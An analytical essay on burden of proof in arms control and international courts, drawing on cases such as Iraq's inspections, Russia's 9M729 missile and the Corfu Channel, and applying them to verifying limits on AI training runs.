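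Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with much wider powers. By the following March, Blix's teams had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix asked for a few more months, but the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles either. It did conclude that Saddam had planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so American worries about the future had some basis.

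Coe and Vaynman believe that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because full access could not have recovered records that Iraq had destroyed, and Washington also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Coe and Vaynman reply to sceptics of inspection that the Iraq Survey Group settled the matter at modest cost. But no surviving government could have offered the access that group had. It worked after the regime had fallen, so it could question captured officials and search the palaces without threatening anybody's hold on power.

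### The 9M729 missile, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its intrusive inspections ended in 2001. Koch and colleagues criticise this time limit because the inspections had stopped long before the United States announced a Russian violation in 2014. The United States did not publicly identify the missile involved, a cruise missile called the 9M729, for three more years. During that time, Russia said that it did not know which missile the Americans meant.

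The United States gave its fullest public explanation in November 2018. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile ground launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

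On 23 January 2019, the Russian defence ministry invited journalists and foreign military attachés to an exhibition hall outside Moscow. The ministry displayed the missile's launch canister beside that of an older missile, the 9M728. Officers said that the new missile had the same engine and fuel tank but a more powerful warhead, and that it could fly 480 kilometres, 10 less than the old one. The United States and most of its allies stayed away.

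Range isn't visible from outside. For a cruise missile with a given engine and shape, it depends mainly on how much of the starting weight is fuel:

**range = a constant × ln(weight with full fuel ÷ weight without fuel)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the constant depends on the missile's speed, its engine and how easily it moves through the air. Visitors looking at a closed canister could learn its length and width but none of these quantities. At the stated range of 480 kilometres, about 4% more fuel would have taken the missile to the 500-kilometre limit.

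Opening the missile would have helped, because the United States alleged that it could fly far beyond the limit, which would require a much larger fuel tank or a much better engine. But the Russians would have chosen which missile to open, so experts would still have had to establish that it was the same model as those in the disputed tests. Inspectors who compare a warhead with a reference similarly need to know that the reference is genuine. A demonstration flight would have shown only that a missile could fly a short distance, which every long-range missile can do.

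Russia was protecting the design of a new weapon, and it may also have been protecting a violation. The United States did not publish the data that would have let others check its claim, because it wanted to protect the methods it had used to track the tests. The treaty provided a commission in which the two sides could argue, but gave nobody the authority to decide between them. NATO governments supported the American finding, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

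The best public evidence came in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The officials had an interest in saying so, but if the figure is right, the display was misleading and the accusation was true.

### What persuaded the accusers

| Case | What the state showed | Who judged | Was its denial true? | What followed |
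|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | The whole cargo | Saudi and Chinese officials, with US experts | Yes, when the ship was searched | The US conceded the search but defended its intelligence |
| Kumchang-ri | The whole tunnel complex, twice | The accuser's own experts | Yes, about a reactor | The US accepted the result for that site |
| South Africa | Plant records, material, sites and staff | The IAEA | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Other governments accepted its account |
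| Iraq | Many sites, some remains, incomplete records | UN inspectors and the IAEA, then the US and its allies | Yes, about stockpiles in 2003 | Invasion |
| 9M729 | A canister and a stated range | Nobody with authority | Probably not | The US left the treaty |

When a dispute was about past activity, the outcome depended on surviving records. South Africa and Iraq had both destroyed weapons without inspectors present, and both had misled inspectors about it. South Africa could reconstruct what it had produced from papers that the plant's staff had written for their own use, years before anyone expected an inspector to read them. Iraq's records were missing some of the figures it most needed. North Korea and China needed hardly any records because each was accused of having something in a particular place, and people could go and look.

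Access helped accused states when it covered everything in the accusation. At Kumchang-ri, the American team had to inspect only one tunnel complex, and three days were enough. At Dammam, the searchers had only one ship to empty. Iraq gave inspectors broad access before the 2003 invasion, but this did not save it. Blix's teams had to search a whole country for things that could fit in a truck, and they could not observe the weapons destruction that Iraq said it had carried out in the summer of 1991.

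Neutral inspectors mattered less than one might expect. The most convincing verdict came from the accuser's own experts at Kumchang-ri, because nobody in Washington could say that a foreign official had been fooled. At Dammam, Saudi Arabia's neutrality allowed China to agree to a search, but the Americans' presence probably did more to make Washington concede. In 2003, two international bodies with years of experience in Iraq failed to persuade the United States.

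The outcomes fit the accusers' interests well. The Clinton administration wanted to save its agreement with North Korea, and most governments wanted South Africa to disarm successfully. By contrast, the United States had been trying to overthrow Saddam for years before the last inspections. Three months before the Russian display, President Donald Trump had announced that he would leave the INF Treaty, so it is hard to imagine any display that would have changed his mind. Koch and colleagues, who studied four violations, likewise suspect that the outcome may depend most on how much each side has at stake.

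Governments' interests do not fully explain how they judged these disputes, though. The United States had nothing to gain from conceding that the Yinhe was not carrying the suspected chemicals, yet it did so within days because its own experts had seen the cargo. Germany and other European allies badly wanted to keep the INF Treaty, but they still accepted that Russia had broken it. Good evidence can apparently make a government accept an unwelcome conclusion, at least when the question is narrow and its own people have seen that evidence.

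A state's earlier lies, and the way they came out, also affected how far inspectors trusted it. De Klerk revealed South Africa's weapons himself, whereas Iraq confessed to most of its biological programme after someone who knew about it had defected. After that, inspectors had reason to treat every gap in Iraq's accounts as another possible lie. Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that British officials who practised hosting such inspections concluded that a host who does not know the answer to a question should find out rather than give a wrong or incomplete one. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

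### The limits of five cases

These five cases are famous because something went badly wrong or unusually well. Accusations that governments settled quietly, or that nobody tested, seldom enter the history books. Tucker notes that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the chemical weapons ban, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. An accused state could easily end up in the same position, neither condemned nor cleared.

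Five cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. If records, access, the inspector's standing and the accuser's interests are each classed as favourable or unfavourable, there are 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The favourable conditions also tended to occur together. South Africa had good records, gave wide access, faced a respected inspector and dealt with governments that wanted to believe it, so nobody can tell which of these it needed.

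The United States was the accuser in four of the cases and had strong influence in the fifth. An accusation by China against the United States might go quite differently, since no government could threaten the United States the way it threatened Iraq. The table's column on truth depends on what was discovered later, so South Africa's row would look the same if the country had successfully hidden a small amount of uranium.

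### What carries over to computation

Uranium enrichment and AI training differ most in the evidence they leave behind. In South Africa, inspectors could measure the uranium-235 that had not gone into bombs because it was still in the enrichment waste. The electricity used in a training run ends up as heat, and the next job overwrites the chips' memory. The finished model remains, but someone can delete it in minutes or carry it away on a drive. An AI verification body that arrived two years late would find no evidence comparable to enrichment waste.

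An accused state would therefore depend even more than South Africa did on records made at the time. The plant's records were persuasive partly because the people who wrote them didn't know what they would later have to prove. A state's own logs gain some of the same credibility if the state commits to them early. Electricity bills and chip invoices also have some of it, because other companies keep them for reasons unrelated to a treaty.

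The Americans could also wait a year between visits to Kumchang-ri because nobody can build a reactor and remove every trace of it in that time. But the 20,000 chips in the running example could complete a forbidden run in 35 hours, so two clean inspections a year apart would be very weak evidence about the months between them unless logs, meters or network taps had been recording throughout.

A state could easily repeat Iraq's mistake under an AI agreement. If the agreement required states to delete certain models, a government embarrassed by what it had trained might delete them before anyone could see them, and then be unable to show what it had deleted. Inviting witnesses would help less than it would have helped Iraq because a model, unlike a missile, can exist in several copies, and watching someone erase a drive proves only that one copy is gone. The state would also need to show where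 the other copies had been.

A tour of a data centre would have much the same weakness as the display near Moscow. Visitors could count the chips and estimate how much computing the site could do, but they couldn't learn what it had done. The alleged pattern of Russian tests also resembles reporting one long training run as several short ones, which Shavit would prevent by requiring each run to start from random weights. The INF Treaty had no equivalent rule to stop Russia from combining what it learned in two kinds of permitted test.

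## Burden of proof in courts and existing treaties

Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute over Russia's missile, so each government kept its own opinion. When states give a court or a treaty body that authority, they also have to decide how it should rule if the evidence is inconclusive. The outcome for an accused state can depend on those rules as much as on its records.

### Who must prove, how strongly, and what silence means

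The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a fire destroys every log from the 20,000-chip cluster in the running example, and nobody has other evidence. If the accuser bears the burden, the accusation fails. If the accused state bears it, the state stays under suspicion or faces penalties, even if it is innocent.

The standard of proof is how sure the judges must be. Suppose an audit of the cluster wrongly fails 5% of innocent states and wrongly passes 5% of guilty ones, and that one accused state in ten is guilty. Out of 1,000 accused states, 95 of the 100 guilty ones would fail the audit, along with 45 of the 900 innocent ones. A state that failed would therefore have a 68% probability of being guilty. That would be enough for a verification body that only has to find guilt more likely than not, but it falls far short of certainty.

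If a state refuses to produce a document, judges may conclude that the document would have hurt the state's case. This is called an adverse inference. It adds to the accuser's evidence, but the accuser still loses if the evidence as a whole falls short of the standard of proof.

Just Security's *Proving Genocide*, written during hearings on Myanmar in January 2026, explains that an accused state has no legal burden to prove an innocent explanation for the facts against it. Offering one is a tactical choice, but a state that offers none risks the judges accepting the accuser's explanation.

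### The rule at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, decides disputes between states that have accepted its authority. In a case Bosnia brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) restated its usual rule that "a party asserting a fact must establish it".

The rule applies to each fact separately. If the United States sued China over a forbidden training run, the United States would have to prove that the run took place. China would not have to prove anything if it simply denied the run, but if it replied that the chips had been broken at the time, it would have to prove that.

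The accused state still has to help provide evidence. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court said that Argentina's burden of proof did not excuse Uruguay from providing relevant evidence it held. The Court can also ask a state for documents. If the state refuses, the Court's Statute provides only that "formal note shall be taken of any refusal", and the Court has no officers to search for the documents.

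Later in 2010 the Court made an exception for proving a negative. Guinea complained that Congo had arrested a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, without telling him why. The Court said it could not generally expect Guinea to prove that something had not happened, when Congo could easily have produced the paperwork if it had. Congo produced none and lost on that point.

Both sides in an AI dispute could cite the Diallo case. The accuser would argue that the accused state has the logs, just as Congo should have had the paperwork. The accused state would answer that it, unlike Congo, is being asked to prove a negative, which no single document could do. I think the second argument is closer to the Court's reasoning, but the first would be hard to dismiss if the treaty required the state to keep logs.

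The Court's views on evidence would favour a state that had committed to its records early. It is cautious about material a party has prepared specially for the case, and prefers "contemporaneous evidence from persons with direct knowledge". It also pays particular attention to reliable evidence that counts against the state it comes from. A log whose fingerprint reached the verification body on the day in question would carry more weight than a report the state's engineers wrote after the accusation.

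### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In its first case, the International Court of Justice (1949) had to decide whether to believe Albania.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. A naval officer testified that he had seen two Yugoslav ships loading mines shortly before the explosions, but the Court required more certainty for such a serious charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

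The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the minelaying just because the mines were in its waters. A state in Albania's position may have to explain what happened, and it cannot simply reply that it doesn't know. But its control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, so the burden stayed with Britain. Because that control also keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

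The Court had plenty of such evidence. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours. Albania's behaviour afterwards also counted against it. It protested about the British ships that came to clear the mines, but not about whoever had mined its waters. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania opened no inquiry. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

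Judge Zoričić, who dissented, thought this last kind of inference unreliable. He argued that governments react to events according to their temperament and experience, and that Albania's government was new and had no experience of international practice. His objection is a good one, because the Court was comparing Albania with an imagined innocent government that knew how to behave. A state accused of prohibited training can protect itself by opening an inquiry as soon as it is accused, even if it is sure there is nothing to find.

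Britain also withheld information in the same case. Albania claimed that the warships had been on a hostile mission, and one commander's report referred to orders called XCU. The Court asked for these orders, but Britain refused to produce them on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

The Court drew no adverse inference. Britain's representative had said that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the coast. The Court also noted that none of the ships had reacted with force, even after two of them hit mines. It judged the voyage by what the ships had done and ruled for Britain by fourteen votes to two. A state accused of prohibited AI training could not count on the same treatment, because outsiders cannot observe what a data centre's chips are computing the way people on shore can watch a ship.

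The judges were stricter about how Britain had collected its evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers had entered Albanian waters without permission, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty. It warned that a right to seize evidence abroad would "be reserved for the most powerful States". But it relied on the mines from that sweep to establish what had been laid in the channel and when. A court might similarly find that an accuser broke the law by stealing a data centre's logs, but still use those logs to rule in the accuser's favour.

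### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

Bosnia accused Serbia of taking part in genocide during the war of the 1990s. Some of the most important evidence was in the minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, which could have shown how far Serbia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia supplied copies with passages blacked out, saying the passages were military secrets.

Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order Serbia to produce the full text. It also argued that, because Serbia had refused to hand it over, Serbia should have to prove that it was not responsible for the killings. The Court declined to order the text or shift the burden of proof. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. On whether to draw an adverse inference from Serbia's refusal, the Court said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's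 suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions.

IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* reports that Sakib Softić, who represented Bosnia, said the Court had told his team it had enough evidence to decide the case. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented and regretted that his colleagues had not acted on the redactions. His regret was reasonable because the war crimes tribunal had received the full minutes on condition that parts stayed secret, so there was already a way to show them to judges without publishing them.

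The high standard of proof made the blacked-out passages more important. Bosnia had asked the Court to decide on the balance of probabilities, but the Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, but not that Serbia had committed it. Few people know whether the passages would have changed that outcome.

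Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued in May that the ICJ's tests seem designed to make findings of genocide rare. One test requires that, when the accuser relies on circumstantial evidence of intent, genocidal intent be the only reasonable conclusion. Six months later, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, its first such finding against any state, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The vote was nine to six, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026). An accuser can therefore win even on the most serious charge.

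No court has said how serious it would be to break a limit on AI training. Judges might treat a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations as something like a customs violation, and a secret attempt to build superintelligence as one of the most serious charges a state could face. The stricter standard of proof would protect an innocent state from being condemned on a failed audit alone, when only 68% of the states that fail it are guilty. It would also make the accuser less likely to bring such a dispute to court.

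### Canada's aircraft loans

In the late 1990s Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Canada, a rival maker of regional aircraft, was illegally subsidising its aircraft exports, partly through cheap loans from a state lender. The panel that heard the case asked Canada for the terms of one deal with an American airline, ASA. Canada had the information but refused to hand it over.

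Canada gave two reasons for withholding the information. It said that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered, and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate. In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, rejected both reasons. A panel may need the information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, so a state cannot decide that question for itself and withhold it. Canada had itself proposed the secrecy rules it objected to, and it asked for the same ones on appeal.

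The Appellate Body then distinguished the burden of proof, a procedural rule for running a dispute fairly, from drawing inferences, which is part of finding the facts in any case. Panels may therefore draw an adverse inference even before the accuser has made a prima facie case. The inference is not a punishment, and the facts must "rationally support" it. Bosnia would later try to join the questions of burden and inference.

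Even so, Canada's refusal worked. The panel had found too little evidence to support an inference, partly because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body said it might well have decided differently, but it let the panel's finding of "not proven" stand. It also pointed out that Brazil could file a new complaint. Brazil did, and in 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's aircraft financing was illegal.

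Other trade rules leave panels less discretion. In certain subsidy disputes, a panel "should draw adverse inferences from instances of non-cooperation" and may fill gaps with the best information available elsewhere. An official also advises the panel on whether the requests for information were reasonable. Treaty drafters can thus decide beforehand what a refusal means, instead of leaving this to judges, and also protect the accused state from unreasonable demands.

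In all three cases the state that withheld evidence avoided an adverse inference. Britain had other evidence in its favour, Bosnia had many other documents to rely on, and Brazil had too few. A state accused of forbidden training would still be taking a risk if it relied on secrecy in court, since the 1999 ruling shows that the same facts could easily have led to an adverse inference.

### Chemical weapons and the duty to clarify

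The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more of an accused state than any of these courts did. Under Article IX, a state facing a challenge inspection has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". The right helps an innocent state, because inspectors at its site cannot refuse to look at the evidence it offers.

The same duty continues when the state invokes managed access to protect its secrets. The Convention's annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits. The state may protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means to clarify" the concern. Under a similar rule, a government that kept inspectors out of a classified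 computing hall would have to offer other evidence, such as power-meter readings.

This duty requires a state to try to convince the inspectors, but not to succeed. A state that has lost its records through no fault of its own can meet it by giving inspectors access to what it has and making its staff available, even if they leave unconvinced. If the state had to succeed, it would be found in violation merely because its records were poor.

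Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report to the treaty's council but don't decide whether a state broke the rules. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes that decision as a political process and calls the Convention rather vague about who makes it. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the council to do so. The voting rules imply that the council can decide.

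Those rules make it much easier to inspect a state than to condemn it. Stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 of the council's 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it. A decision that the state broke the Convention would need two-thirds of the council, or 28 votes, so 14 members could block it. If the council can't agree, the accused state is neither condemned nor cleared. A court has to rule for one side, and the rule on burden of proof determines which, but the Convention has no equivalent rule for the council.

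Trapp reports that the system worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's civil war, when geopolitical rivalry split the members. Both an innocent state with few allies and the accuser of a guilty state with many allies would have reason to worry about such a system, because alliances could affect the outcome.

The accuser takes some risk too. After an inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to ask for one. If so, Article IX requires the council to "examine whether the requesting State Party should bear any of the financial implications". The threat is mild, because the council only has to consider making the accuser pay, and the payment would cover the inspection, not the value of any leaked secrets. It is also untested, as are challenge inspections themselves.

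### Nuclear safeguards and the third answer

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, keep records of it and let inspectors check them. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency's governing board can find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. The board can report this finding, which no court can make, to the United Nations Security Council.

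Such a finding means that the state's records and the inspectors' measurements have not provided enough assurance. It does not accuse the state of building a bomb. In practice this puts much of the burden on the state, because the agency can raise the alarm without first finding a missing kilogram of plutonium. In return, the board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

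The board used this power against North Korea in April 1993. North Korea had declared separating a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium there had been. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The board found that North Korea was violating its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

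Britain pleaded military secrecy in 1949 and suffered no penalty. North Korea made a similar plea but was still brought before the Security Council, because it had promised in advance to account for its nuclear material and a gap in that account was enough. The Council's immediate response was to call on North Korea to cooperate, without imposing sanctions.

For a state with only the standard agreement, the agency normally concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful use. It concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use only for states that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. This wider conclusion covers whether a state's declaration is complete as well as whether it is correct. A state that allowed checks only at its known data centres could get at most the equivalent of the narrower conclusion.

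### Iraq's full account

The Security Council placed a far heavier burden on Iraq. Resolution 687, from April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all its banned weapons. That August, the Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes. Resolution 1441, from November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration", and Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages.

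These duties required Iraq to achieve a result. The Security Council had already decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, so Iraq had to prove that it had changed. Under Resolution 1441, false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with any failure to cooperate fully, would count as a further breach. Because its records had gaps, Iraq could not have given a complete account even if every official had told the truth.

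The default outcome also worked against Iraq. Under Resolution 687, the ban on its exports would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had met all its weapons obligations. Any of the five permanent members could veto that decision, so one unconvinced member was enough to keep the ban in place. At the International Court of Justice, by contrast, an accuser has to persuade a majority of the judges.

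### Why treaty bodies ask more than courts

| Who decides | What the accused state owes | What happens if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Help with evidence it holds | The accuser loses |
| WTO panel | Information the panel requests | The accuser loses |
| Chemical weapons council | Every reasonable effort to show compliance | The council may decide nothing |
| IAEA board | A declaration, records and access | The board can report that the agency is unable to verify |
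| Security Council, on Iraq | A complete account | The sanctions continue |

Courts do not usually require a state to disprove whatever a rival alleges. States that join an arms control treaty give up some of this protection, each agreeing to show that it is keeping the limits in exchange for seeing that its rivals are too. An accused state under such a treaty has little basis for objecting when inspectors ask for evidence, since it joined partly to get the same evidence from others.

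A court usually rules on damage that has already happened, and its judgment is final. An inspection agency tries to warn of a bomb before a state has one, and if it waited for conclusive proof, it might be too late. It can act on weaker evidence than a court because it can change its answer. If North Korea had opened the two sites in May 1993 and the waste had matched its declaration, the board could have withdrawn its finding.

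Iraq's burden of proof, by contrast, came from terms the Security Council imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war. The Council could not impose such terms on the United States or China, the states most likely to accuse each other of forbidden training, because both can veto its decisions. Either of them would bear a burden of proof only if it had accepted one before it knew whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

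## What refusing to disclose shows, and how an AI agreement could divide the burden

Two governments negotiating such a burden would have to decide what a refusal to disclose means. An accused state that won't open its logs may be hiding a forbidden training run, or it may be protecting a weapons programme or an efficient training method. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers rather than states.

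### When proof is free

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what buyers should infer when a seller says nothing. In one example, a seller has closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each holds and can leave a box unlabelled, but can't lie on the label, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee.

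A seller with a full box of 100 apples will label it to get the full price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds 99 at most, so a seller with 99 will use a label too, and so on down to one apple. Only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, so buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers also assume the worst about a vague label. If it reads "at least six apples", they expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

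Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very bad news. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. This result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing.

If both conditions held, any innocent state that was accused would prove its innocence, so a refusal would show guilt. Daily commitments largely meet the condition about missing evidence, because the state could not claim that it never kept a log. It could still claim that a fire destroyed the log, and the body could not easily tell whether that was true. The claim would be less believable if the agreement required a second copy at another site.

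### When proof costs secrets

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before its owner discloses it (summarised in Richarson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

The apples show why. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that labelling a box costs as much as 10 apples. If all sellers with fewer than *t* apples stay silent, an unlabelled box holds *t* ÷ 2 apples on average, and buyers will pay for that many. A seller with exactly *t* apples does equally well with or without a label:

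**t − 10 = t ÷ 2, so t = 20**

Sellers with fewer than 20 apples therefore stay silent, so an unlabelled box may hold as many as 19. If a label costs as much as 25 apples, sellers with fewer than 50 stay silent. If it costs as much as 50 apples, no seller gains from using one, and buyers learn nothing from a seller's silence.

Proving its innocence could harm an accused state by revealing its secrets, and the harm would vary from state to state. A state might lose little by opening its records if its chips only answer customers' questions, but more if they also run weapons simulations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspections carry the greatest security risk when a technology has many uses across the armed forces and the civilian economy, as AI chips increasingly do. An innocent state will disclose only if it expects the suspicion to hurt it more than the loss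 of secrets.

### How much a refusal proves

Suppose that one accused state in ten is guilty and that 95% of guilty states refuse to disclose. Among 1,000 accused states, 95 of the 100 guilty ones would refuse. The meaning of a refusal then depends on how many of the 900 innocent states also refuse:

**chance of guilt after a refusal = guilty states that refuse ÷ all states that refuse**

| Share of innocent states that refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Guilty states that refuse | Chance that a refusing state is guilty |
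|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 95 | 91% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Guilty states behave the same way in every row, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of guilt only because fewer innocent states have a reason to refuse.

Better ways of proving innocence without revealing secrets would therefore put more pressure on a state that still refuses. Most innocent states would refuse to let foreign inspectors read the code of a weapons simulation, so the body would learn almost nothing from that refusal. Few would refuse if they could answer the accusation with one signed statement that no run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, so a refusal would then be more suspicious.

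An accuser can abuse the same reasoning by demanding more than any state would disclose and then citing the refusal as evidence of guilt. Before drawing an inference, the body should ask how many innocent states would have agreed to the request. Today, often few would, because nobody has finished building the methods that reveal least, such as zero-knowledge proofs of a large training run.

Guilty states would also adapt by handing over forged records more often once refusing counted heavily against them. If only 40% of guilty states refused, along with 10% of innocent ones, the chance of guilt after a refusal would fall from 51% to 31%. The body would still benefit, because a forged record gives it something to test.

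### Why a state may prefer doubt

A state with nothing to hide may refuse to prove its innocence even when proof costs little and reveals no other secrets. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons. In the model, inspectors never make mistakes and inspections cost very little, so neither error nor expense explains a refusal.

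The small power doesn't know what kind of leader it faces. A dove does not want to attack, and a hawk attacks even if the small power has the weapons. An opportunist attacks if the small power turns out to be unarmed. Suppose the chances are 50% for a dove, 40% for an opportunist and 10% for a hawk. A small power that lets inspectors show that it is unarmed then faces a 50% chance of attack, from opportunists and hawks together. If it stays silent, some opportunists will hold back in case it is armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

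In the model, an armed small power may refuse to reveal its weapons because the big power also worries that the small power's leader is reckless enough to share them with terrorists. Showing the weapons could convince the big power that the leader is that reckless, and provoke the attack that the weapons were meant to prevent. Armed and unarmed powers may therefore both refuse, and a refusal then doesn't change the chance of guilt. If only unarmed powers refused, refusing would expose them, in the same way as the empty apple boxes.

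Forced inspections can even backfire. A small power that knows inspectors will expose its weakness has more reason to arm, and in the case Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, it always tries to. If it can leave its rival unsure whether it is armed, it may not try. They find that every type of big-power leader can be better off with this ambiguity when weapons are expensive but still affordable. If weapons cost so much that the small power would not try to acquire them anyway, ambiguity doesn't help the big power. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm with or without inspections, and an opportunist would rather have inspections. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed.

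Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime which found that he told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. This motive is compatible with his fear of what inspectors would learn about his own security.

The model fits the United States and China less well, because each can deter an attack with nuclear weapons and does not need to keep others unsure about its AI. A government that had fallen far behind might still want to hide this from its rival. Proofs that reveal only whether a state kept to a limit would help here too. A signed statement that no training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations does not show whether the largest run came close to the limit or used a hundredth of it, so the state could prove its compliance without revealing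 how far behind it was.

### Four ways to divide the burden

Harack and colleagues list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the difficulties of checking compliance with an AI agreement. An accuser can make its case with one piece of evidence, such as a copy of the forbidden model, while the accused state has to account for every chip. Negotiators could respond to this imbalance in at least four ways.

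An AI agreement could make the accuser prove the violation, as courts normally do. No state would then have to open a weapons laboratory just because a rival suspected it, and a state that lost its records by accident would not be condemned for it. But the accuser could rarely prove anything, so the rule would also protect most guilty states. For example, a forbidden run on 480 chips inside a declared data centre of 20,000 may leave no sign that a satellite or a foreign intelligence service could detect.

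One argument for putting the burden of proof on the accused state is that it holds the logs. If it knows it will lose whenever its records are poor, it has a strong reason to keep good ones. The objection is that an accuser would need only to make an allegation, and honest states would also lose, either over a small error in the utilisation estimate or because they cannot rule out a hidden data centre.

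A compromise is to shift the burden of proof to the accused state once the accuser has shown credible evidence, such as an engineer's testimony or photographs of an undeclared building with a large power supply. This screens out the weakest accusations and requires the state that has the information to answer the rest. The accuser may struggle to show that its evidence is credible, because the best of it may come from a spy or an intercepted message, which it will not want to show to the government it is spying on. It could show the evidence to a small panel instead, but the accused state would then have to answer evidence it had not seen, and might suspect the accuser of inventing it.

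The fourth option concerns refusal itself. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could presume that an uncooperative state has committed the underlying violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the refusal as a separate procedural violation. Panda (2026) likewise notes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that a state that fails to submit to nuclear safeguards is in noncompliance.

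Whether refusing to disclose is treated as a sign of guilt or only as a procedural violation matters a great deal to an innocent state. Suppose half of innocent states refuse, so that a refusing state has a 17% chance of being guilty. A body that presumed guilt would then be wrong about 83% of the states that refused. If it found only a procedural violation, it would be right every time, because every state that refused had broken its promise to answer.

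If refusing to disclose is treated as a procedural violation, the penalty is hard to set. A guilty state will accept a small penalty to avoid a finding that it trained a forbidden model. But if the penalty is as large as the one for forbidden training, an innocent state with real secrets is no better off than under a presumption of guilt. A penalty that grew with each week of refusal would at least give the state time to find another way to answer.

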